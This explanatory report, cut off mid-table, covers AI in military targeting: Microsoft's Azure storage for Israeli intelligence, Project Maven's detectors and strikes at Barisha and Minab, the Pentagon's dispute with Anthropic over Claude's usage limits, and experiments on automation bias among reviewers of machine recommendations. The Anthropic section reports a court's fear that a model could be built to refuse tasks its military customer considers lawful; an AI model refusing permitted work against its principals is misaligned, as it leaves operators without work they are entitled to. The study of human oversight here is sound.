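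In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported, with Local Call and The Guardian, that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Previously, the unit could store the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have belonged to the unit.

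Three Israeli intelligence sources said that officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that the army used the archive to find an excuse to arrest someone when it didn't have a good enough reason. That should worry anyone who relies on the army's records of who was a militant, because an archive this large will contain something suspicious about almost anybody.

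In May, Microsoft (2025) said a first review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September the company's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

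Smith gave surveillance as the reason and did not mention Lavender or airstrikes in his message. Microsoft never looked at the stored data, out of respect for its customer's privacy, so it could not have established how officers used the recordings. After the August report, the IDF had said that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft then found.

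Unit 8200 probably lost time and money because of Microsoft's decision but kept the archive. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

The IDF has not announced any punishment over a strike that began with a Lavender score. Sariel resigned as commander of Unit 8200 in 2024, but over the failure to foresee the 7 October attack. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli branch, left in May 2026, and Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributed his departure to the company's inquiry into the branch's ties with the defence ministry.

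Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with a final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, whose findings had not changed since September. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and a new channel for employees to raise concerns, anonymously if they wish. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticised the report for leaving out the departures in Israel. Microsoft still sells the Israeli defence ministry cloud and AI services, including language translation.

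## Maven: from drone video in Somalia to the 2026 Iran war

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017. Unlike Lavender, which scored people, Maven's first programs marked people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. They used computer vision, a kind of machine learning that recognises things in images. Such a program learns from pictures in which people have already labelled the objects. It can mark a shape as a truck, but a person has to judge whether the driver is a fighter.

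The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It puts satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one map. Journalist Katrina Manson, author of *Project Maven* (2026), called it "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The Pentagon added Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to the system in late 2024 and has since begun removing it.

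Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from Manson's book, because the budget is classified and the Pentagon has long kept the project exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Manson interviewed hundreds of people, many of whom had worked on Maven. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, warned that readers might wonder whether she sometimes got a curated view, though he found her even-handed.

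### The first detectors

Maven's team sent its first algorithms to a US base at Baledogle in Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would not upset many people.

The software checked each frame of video separately, so the marker on an object flickered on and off. At 30 frames a second, a detector that recognises a truck in 60% of frames misses it in 12 frames every second. The software also marked far too many things. The special operators found it useless and disconnected it.

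Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or with a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon on his shoulder. The breakthrough came during a live raid, when an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong, according to Kraus.

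Google supplied some of the early algorithms but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir then built the map that became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020, and from 2022 used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, with 267 sent on the busiest day. Every US combatant command now uses the system. In spring 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a formal programme of record, as CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) noted.

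### From a detection to a strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher parked among trees. A detector marks the shape as a probable launcher, and the system highlights the image for an intelligence analyst. The analyst compares the image with other data and either dismisses the detection or proposes the launcher as a target. Staff check whether the target is lawful to attack and decide how urgent it is. The software shows which friendly unit is best placed to strike and suggests a weapon and a route. A commander approves the strike on the same screen, the unit fires, and analysts record the damage in the system.

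*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, describes most of these steps. Without the software, staff do them by hand in separate systems and have many chances to make mistakes when copying and matching data.

Manson counted six points in this cycle where a human used to act. With the Maven Smart System, computers replaced the human at three of them, and at another the human only supervised. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Her count dates from 2023 and 2024. One officer told her how he approved the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

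Probasco found that a cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and one person made each decision, each would have 72 seconds per target. That may be plenty for a tank in an open field, but it is very little for a building whose use may have changed.

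The language model added another way to find targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that commanders could ask the combined system for a list of targets such as missile batteries or communications sites, ranked by strategic importance, and could get a new list within minutes of an attack. An analyst can check a detector's output by looking at the marked spot in the image, but checking a ranked list requires going back to the records behind each entry, and those records can be wrong too.

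### How accurate the detectors were

All the published measurements are history, since the newest date from 2024 and image recognition has improved since then.

| When and where | Reported result |
| --- | --- |
| Middle East, first week of combat trials, about December 2017 | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building |
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong |
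| First generation, unfamiliar terrain | Accuracy below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Tanks, reported in 2024 | Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow; soldiers 84% |

The first figure comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, and the tank figures come from a report carried by Nordot. The figures for unfamiliar terrain are from Manson's book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

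These numbers are hard to compare. The second row describes precision, while the other rows give an undefined "accuracy". If Maven identified 60 of every 100 tanks, its miss rate was 40%, but we still wouldn't know how often it called a tractor a tank.

Soldiers did better than Maven at identifying tanks, but the software could still be more useful because it can check more images. If 10,000 images contain one tank each and soldiers have time to look at 1,000, they find 840 tanks, while a detector that checks all 10,000 finds 6,000. The detector will also raise more false alarms, which a person has to dismiss.

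Even a perfect detector would only partly settle whether a target is military. Recognising a tank is nearly enough, since few civilians drive tanks, but recognising a van is almost no help because many civilians drive vans.

### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm worker, was on his way home from an olive press in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The shortest road to his village ran through Barisha, he told NPR (2023), and the three men did not know American soldiers were nearby.

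US helicopters fired on the van, then on the men after they got out. Both friends died. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand.

Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. According to the retelling in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), most of the US cameras and other sensors were trained on the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

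The detector correctly identified a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake came afterwards, when people judged what the vehicle was doing there. General McKenzie, the commander who later took responsibility for the Kabul strike, said that the van "displayed hostile intent" and came towards the troops, but a van going home along that road would also have come towards them.

The military's evidence that the two dead men were combatants is thin. It reached that conclusion in 2020 although it had found no weapons, according to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). Residents and medical staff told NPR that the men were civilians. The Pentagon rejected Barakat's claim and opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

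Maven lowered the miss rate in Barisha, as its makers intended. Without it, soldiers might have missed the van, or they might have seen it a little later and closer, with even less time to think. The public record doesn't show how long the commander had to decide, or whether he knew that software had found the vehicle.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether Maven made attacks more or less dangerous for civilians overall. On 18 November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there. Airwars, which counts civilian casualties from local reports and other public sources, had records for both periods.

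| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike (derived) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike.

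That rise may be partly chance. If "about 1 in 7" means nine of the 64 strikes and "more than 1 in 5" means 32 of the 153, a gap this large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The larger problem is that the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the near-certainty rules there. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any software. The Intercept (2025) had earlier linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the looser rules alone.

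Another reason for caution is that the operators in Somalia disconnected Maven soon after it arrived, so it probably had little influence on strikes for part of the "after" period.

A better comparison would need a list of strikes in which staff used Maven, or figures from a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was not yet in use. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. The Intercept acknowledged that other factors contributed and called it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

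Shabibi's article also found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the same weaknesses apply to this finding. Maven could have prevented some deaths in Somalia while the looser rules caused more, and the totals would look the same.

The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the US military still maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018.

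### A strike the military could not classify

The US military may not know which strikes used Maven. On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. A strike on a parked car that night killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

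Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argued in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know. People told Manson that systems like Maven could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data, which lets investigators trace how a target came to appear on screen. If the system keeps such records, the most likely explanation for the spokesperson's answer is that the staff who assess civilian casualties do not look at them. Airwars has read hundreds of these assessments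 and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

### The first weeks of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video briefing on 11 March that his forces were using a variety of AI tools to sift through vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders could "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He did not name Maven, but other officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Central Command also told Manson that AI had shortened some tasks from hours or days to seconds.

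Speed only partly explains the number of strikes. Manson pointed out that a thousand strikes in a day need not be the result of AI. The first day's targets came from a list prepared in advance, and an air force with enough missiles and time to plan could strike a long list without any machine learning. Software made compiling that list much faster.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Early counts were above 170 dead. The local prosecutor's final count in April was 156, including 73 boys, 47 girls and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg counted at least 123 children.

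The Pentagon has not published the report of its investigation, so its findings are known mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises their account at length. The school stood on land that once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site.

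| Chance to catch the error | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Satellite images from 2017 and 2018 showed new walls, painted buildings and a football pitch | The database kept the old label |
| In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site | The note stayed in a separate system that did not feed the database |
| Analysts reviewed the building again in later years | Nobody updated the database |
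| Staff prepared the target list in early 2026 | Work that used to take hours took minutes, and the imagery was about seven years old |
| Civilian-harm specialists could have checked the site | Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and no specialist looked |

The last check was optional, but several people would have needed less than a minute with a current photograph to see a playground.

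The officials also blamed excessive reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality.

This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because the staff seem to have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked. People who over-trust a machine usually do so by accepting an answer it has given.

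Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* noted that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. In March officials had told The New York Times that the cause was unlikely to be new technology and more probably human error. That fits the later findings, because the wrong label predated the software's role, though reliance on AI helps explain why nobody corrected it.

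Much of AI's role is still unknown. The site went through Maven with many others and became a recommended target for the first day, but the public accounts do not show whether software ranked it highly or only kept it on a list that people had compiled. They also don't show whether Claude handled the record, how long anyone spent on it, or whether the strike would have gone ahead if staff had prepared the list by hand. Analysts had missed the error for years without wartime pressure, which suggests that slower work might not have saved the school, although they were not deciding whether to destroy it at the time.

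Preparing targets faster can increase the number of mistakes even when the software adds no errors of its own. Suppose that one database entry in 200 is badly out of date and that review catches none of these errors. A list of 100 targets then has about a 40% chance of including at least one mistake, and a list of 1,000 includes five on average. An army that can prepare ten times as many targets needs a much better check on each one to keep the number of mistakes from rising.

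The circumstances make the hurry harder to defend. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when a government chooses when to start.

By mid-October the investigation had been nearly complete for months. That month The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions meant to force the report's release. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and in July President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

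### The case that AI protects civilians

The military and its suppliers argue that tools like Maven can make strikes safer. A Palantir spokesperson, answering questions about the Somalia study, called the technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The argument is reasonable, since software doesn't get tired and can monitor the whole picture at once. In Somalia it detected a person whom trained observers had missed, and it could detect a child near a target in the same way.

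One member of the Maven team applied this to the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, in which Maven had no part. He wrote that the ten civilians killed would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. That claim is too strong. The analysts' main mistake was to read water containers and a laptop bag as signs of a bomb, and a program that labels objects would probably have labelled them containers and a bag. He may be right about the last moments, though. Video showed a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch, and software that marked the child on the strike team's screen might have stopped the attack.

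The most concrete evidence in the military's favour comes from the response to the Minab school strike. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that should rule it out. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the functions had already found some anomalies. If even one of those was another school, the check was worth building, but the claim rests on one anonymous person and includes no figures.

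A Google engineer who had opposed the Maven contract complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives and "don't really specify how". Kraus thought this was easy to answer, since AI can spot civilians whom humans miss, but he found the net effect unclear because faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. In Somalia, strikes rose 2.4-fold, so civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep total civilian deaths the same.

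The Pentagon could test the claim. It has more than 1,000 assessments of past civilian casualties and presumably still has video of some of the strikes. It could run the current detectors on that video and count how many of the victims they would have marked before the launch. It could also run them on video of other strikes to count false alarms. If it has done this, it has not published the results.

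### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While Claude was helping to prepare targets in Iran, the Pentagon was trying to get rid of it. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

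Anthropic argued that today's best models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that mass domestic surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. The Pentagon replied that it does not conduct such surveillance and already has a policy on autonomous weapons. It worried that a supplier's restrictions might stop the software from doing a lawful task during an operation. Talks failed, and in early March 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth's department formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Contractors then had to certify that they did not use Claude in their military work.

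Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department relied on two laws. The courts disagreed, partly because the laws differ. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, mainly concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate it, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains.

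In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on the narrower law and found the label unlawful. She wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court had earlier refused to suspend the ban while it considered the broader law. It weighed what it saw as mainly financial harm to Anthropic against the needs of wartime procurement, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks that the department considered necessary and within the contract. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held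 that the law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her point has some force because an open refusal, unlike sabotage, lets a customer plan around it or buy elsewhere. The majority answers that the military may also need to keep the refusing product out of its contractors' systems, where a failure could still disrupt an operation.

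The dispute has less to do with Maven than its timing suggests. Anthropic's limit on weapons concerned systems that attack without human involvement, and in Maven a commander still approves each strike. Neither of the two limits would have prevented the military from using Claude for target lists in Iran. According to Airwars, the military was reportedly still using Claude widely there after the ban. Manson has also reported that Anthropic entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms but was not selected.

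She also doubted that a company could enforce such limits, since no supplier sees everything the military does with its tools on classified networks. A limit written into a contract depends on the customer's honesty. A limit is easier to enforce if the model is trained to refuse certain requests, but such training was what worried the appeals court.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon may continue removing Claude and may forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still buy it. Judge Lin's decision on the other law stands. The appeals panel delayed when its ruling takes effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic said it was considering further review. The Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and other companies to do Claude's work.

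## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Human review protects people only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong. Armies and border agencies rarely learn how often reviewers notice its mistakes. Experimenters can measure this because they know the right answers and can plant mistakes.

Automation bias leads reviewers to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert, as seems to have happened before the Minab school strike. Algorithm aversion leads them to reject advice they had good reason to accept, which can also cause deaths. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

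### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), involved 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more with part of the plane hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

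In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right only about half the time, regardless of the description.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, people with a little knowledge about 25%, and those who knew most about 16%. The researchers attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on AI could make reviewers more likely to accept its advice.

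I would be wrong to read much automation bias into the 23%, though.

The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice. Together, the factors the researchers measured, including knowledge of AI, explained only about 2% of the variation in switching.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

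| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were about half as likely as civilians to accept wrong advice from the AI. The researchers also concluded from the table's bottom row that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

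That second conclusion is doubtful. Advice was right in about half of the rounds, so rejecting good advice in 45% of all rounds would mean refusing nine out of ten correct suggestions. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant. But it counts 516 rounds, and there were only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with advice in four of the nine conditions). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI, so that keeping a right answer was counted as rejecting good advice. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because they count only people who changed their minds.

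The cadets' advantage may not come from military training. They were better at the task itself, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Earning bonus points for a course is also very different from working through a target list as an officer, although these cadets will become officers.

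### A robot that gave random advice

Reviewers do much worse when they have nothing to check the advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people. In each trial, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot, present in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. It warned them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its responses were random. They could then revise their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

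Participants were right 72.1% of the time on their own. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. It would have fallen to about 46% if they had reversed their answers at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, so they still used some judgement. They were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than "civilian" to "enemy".

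The task resembles the position of an analyst who sees a high score without the reasons for it. The analyst has a vague impression of his own, and the machine seems more likely to be right. But the researchers did not intend the task to resemble real target identification, and fading memory is a poor model of an intelligence file.

### Faces and passports

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested a job closer to a border guard's. In an online experiment, 129 US residents judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs vanished after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated face-recognition system's verdict and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

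With the system's help, the reviewers' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still far below what the system achieved alone. Over the whole experiment, the machine made 774 mistakes in 10,062 decisions, and the people reviewing it made about 2,100. A rough reconstruction from the published counts suggests that they corrected about 200 of the machine's errors and overruled about 1,550 of its correct answers. When the machine disagreed with them, they were poor at judging whether it was right, accepting its answer about 50% of the time when it was right and about 40% when it was wrong.

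Time pressure made participants rely on the machine more. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after two seconds of viewing and 14.8% after ten. They were not significantly more likely to accept the machine's errors under pressure, but it made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to tell whether pressure had an effect.

The participants were novices, and half of the pairs showed two different people, whereas impostors are rare at a real border. But experience may not help much. *Man vs Machine*, from the University of Reading, describes a test in which border guards looked for morphed passport photographs, which blend two faces so that two people can use one document. Even with a trusted live photograph for comparison, the guards were right 64.7% of the time and specialists in comparing faces 72.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most senior document examiners did about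 eight percentage points better than their first-level colleagues.

### Soldiers who trusted the machine too little

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experiment on military personnel, found the opposite. The study, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of an AI system used in targeting. Its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion.

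According to a reader's summary in the comments under Schneier's post, the two experiments compared recommendations from an AI with those from human analysts. Participants preferred the human analysts, but less strongly in the second experiment, where they also saw three pieces of source data.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described in Gaza. Another commenter wondered whether the soldiers in the experiment behaved differently because researchers were watching. They also had no commander demanding more targets. Both could be true, since the experiment measured what soldiers prefer when free to choose and the officers described what they did under orders.

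Soldiers who are averse to machine recommendations do not necessarily catch the errors in them. Someone who approves fewer strikes because a machine proposed them will reject sound and unsound proposals alike. This may still save civilians if the default is not to fire.

The Australian Army Research Centre found a more extreme kind of neglect in realistic simulations where participants had to decide whether to use lethal force. Its researchers observed what participants did instead of asking them, and concluded that people may sometimes ignore an AI tool's data completely.

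### Why reviewers go wrong

One cause of automation bias is the machine's reliability. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking a machine that is nearly always right seems like a waste of time, so the reviewer is least alert when a rare error occurs. In a 1992 flight-simulator experiment, three-quarters of pilots followed an automated checklist's incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire.

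In experiments on public-sector decisions, participants overrode an algorithm when the evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow its advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. An analyst with a fixed idea of what a terrorist looks like could likewise treat a matching risk score as confirmation, much as the Kabul strike team read each errand as further evidence of a bomb.

People can also shift responsibility to the machine. In an online experiment, 200 people estimated prices with advice from an AI. Explanations made them less likely to accept false advice, but also made them trust the AI more and hold it more responsible. People who trusted the AI more and held it more responsible tended to accept more false advice.

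A chain of reviewers adds another risk, because each can assume that somebody else has checked properly. None of the experiments above tested such a chain, but it would be worth testing, since several people had a chance to notice the school in Minab.

### How many reviewers a system needs

Volume limits review even if every reviewer is skilled and unbiased. The number of analysts a system needs each day is

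$$\text{analysts on duty} = \frac{\text{flags per day} \times \text{minutes per flag}}{60 \times \text{hours of review per shift}}$$

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, note that Heathrow Airport handled more than 235,000 international travellers a day in July 2023. Suppose software flags 2% of them, or 4,700 people a day, and an analyst can spend six hours of a shift reviewing.

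| Time per flag | Hours of review per day | Analysts on duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 26 | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 157 | 27 |
| 10 minutes | 783 | 131 |
| 30 minutes | 2,350 | 392 |

Spending ten minutes on each flag, seven days a week, would take about 183 analysts working five days a week, not counting holiday cover. If the agency employs only enough analysts to put 27 on duty, they can spend two minutes on each flag, whatever the rules require. Lowering the threshold so that the software flags 5% of travellers would cut that to 48 seconds.

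Volume also affects what reviewers expect to find. If 1% of flags are real threats, an analyst who spends ten minutes on each sees 36 a day and finds a real threat about once every three shifts. Dismissing every flag unread would be right 99% of the time. The Israeli army believed Lavender's list was 90% correct, in which case a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right nine times out of ten. In both cases careful checking hardly changes the daily results, so reviewers can easily lose the habit.

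### Whether rules on human oversight make things worse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He writes that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the protection these laws promise. He also argues that officials who assume a person will catch the errors adopt flawed tools with a false sense of security, and that the vendors and policymakers responsible face less accountability for the damage. Blame can then fall on the reviewer, who had little chance of preventing the damage.

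American border software offers some support for this, since DHS has applied fewer safeguards to some tools because a person checks the output.

Defenders of human review argue that it works when reviewers have time, evidence that does not come from the machine, and the authority to refuse, and fails when they don't. The West Point cadets could check the advice against the picture, and they followed wrong advice about 8% of the time. Holbrook's participants had only their memory, and they reversed most of their answers when a robot disagreed at random. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results differ in the direction this argument predicts. European reviewers of passenger flags, who are allowed to discard a flag, reject about four in five.

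The experiments provide almost no evidence about the effect of authority, because participants could always refuse without consequences. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing orders to trust an algorithm more than it deserves would cause errors even if no individual were biased. They doubt reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide, and think its use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If that is right, training the operators would not have fixed the problem.

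Green's argument is too strong if it means human review can never work. But his point about accountability still holds, because a law can require a reviewer without providing any of the conditions that make review effective. An agency that relies on review should therefore have to show that its reviewers catch errors. It could mix flags it knows to be false into the daily queue and count how many its analysts approve.

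### Tested ways to improve review

Telling reviewers how accurate a machine is made no significant difference overall in an experiment by Kokje and colleagues. The 94 participants, from German universities, matched faces with the help of a system that was right about 93% of the time. In different blocks, the screen gave its accuracy as 95%, as 70% or as unknown. When the system was wrong, participants had about 44% higher odds of answering correctly with the 70% label than with the 95% label. When it was right, their odds were 17% lower with the 70% label. The labels changed how much people trusted the system but did not help them tell when it was wrong.

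Explanations have a similar limitation. They made the Israeli personnel more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are good. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened ideas with advice from a language model. Those who also got a written explanation were especially likely to follow the model's recommendations to reject an idea, even when those recommendations were wrong.

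Other researchers have tested warnings and screen layouts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people adopted less of an AI's bias when they were warned. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) tested 180 untrained people on a copy of the face-search software that Italian police use, which returns 50 candidates.

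| Measure | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
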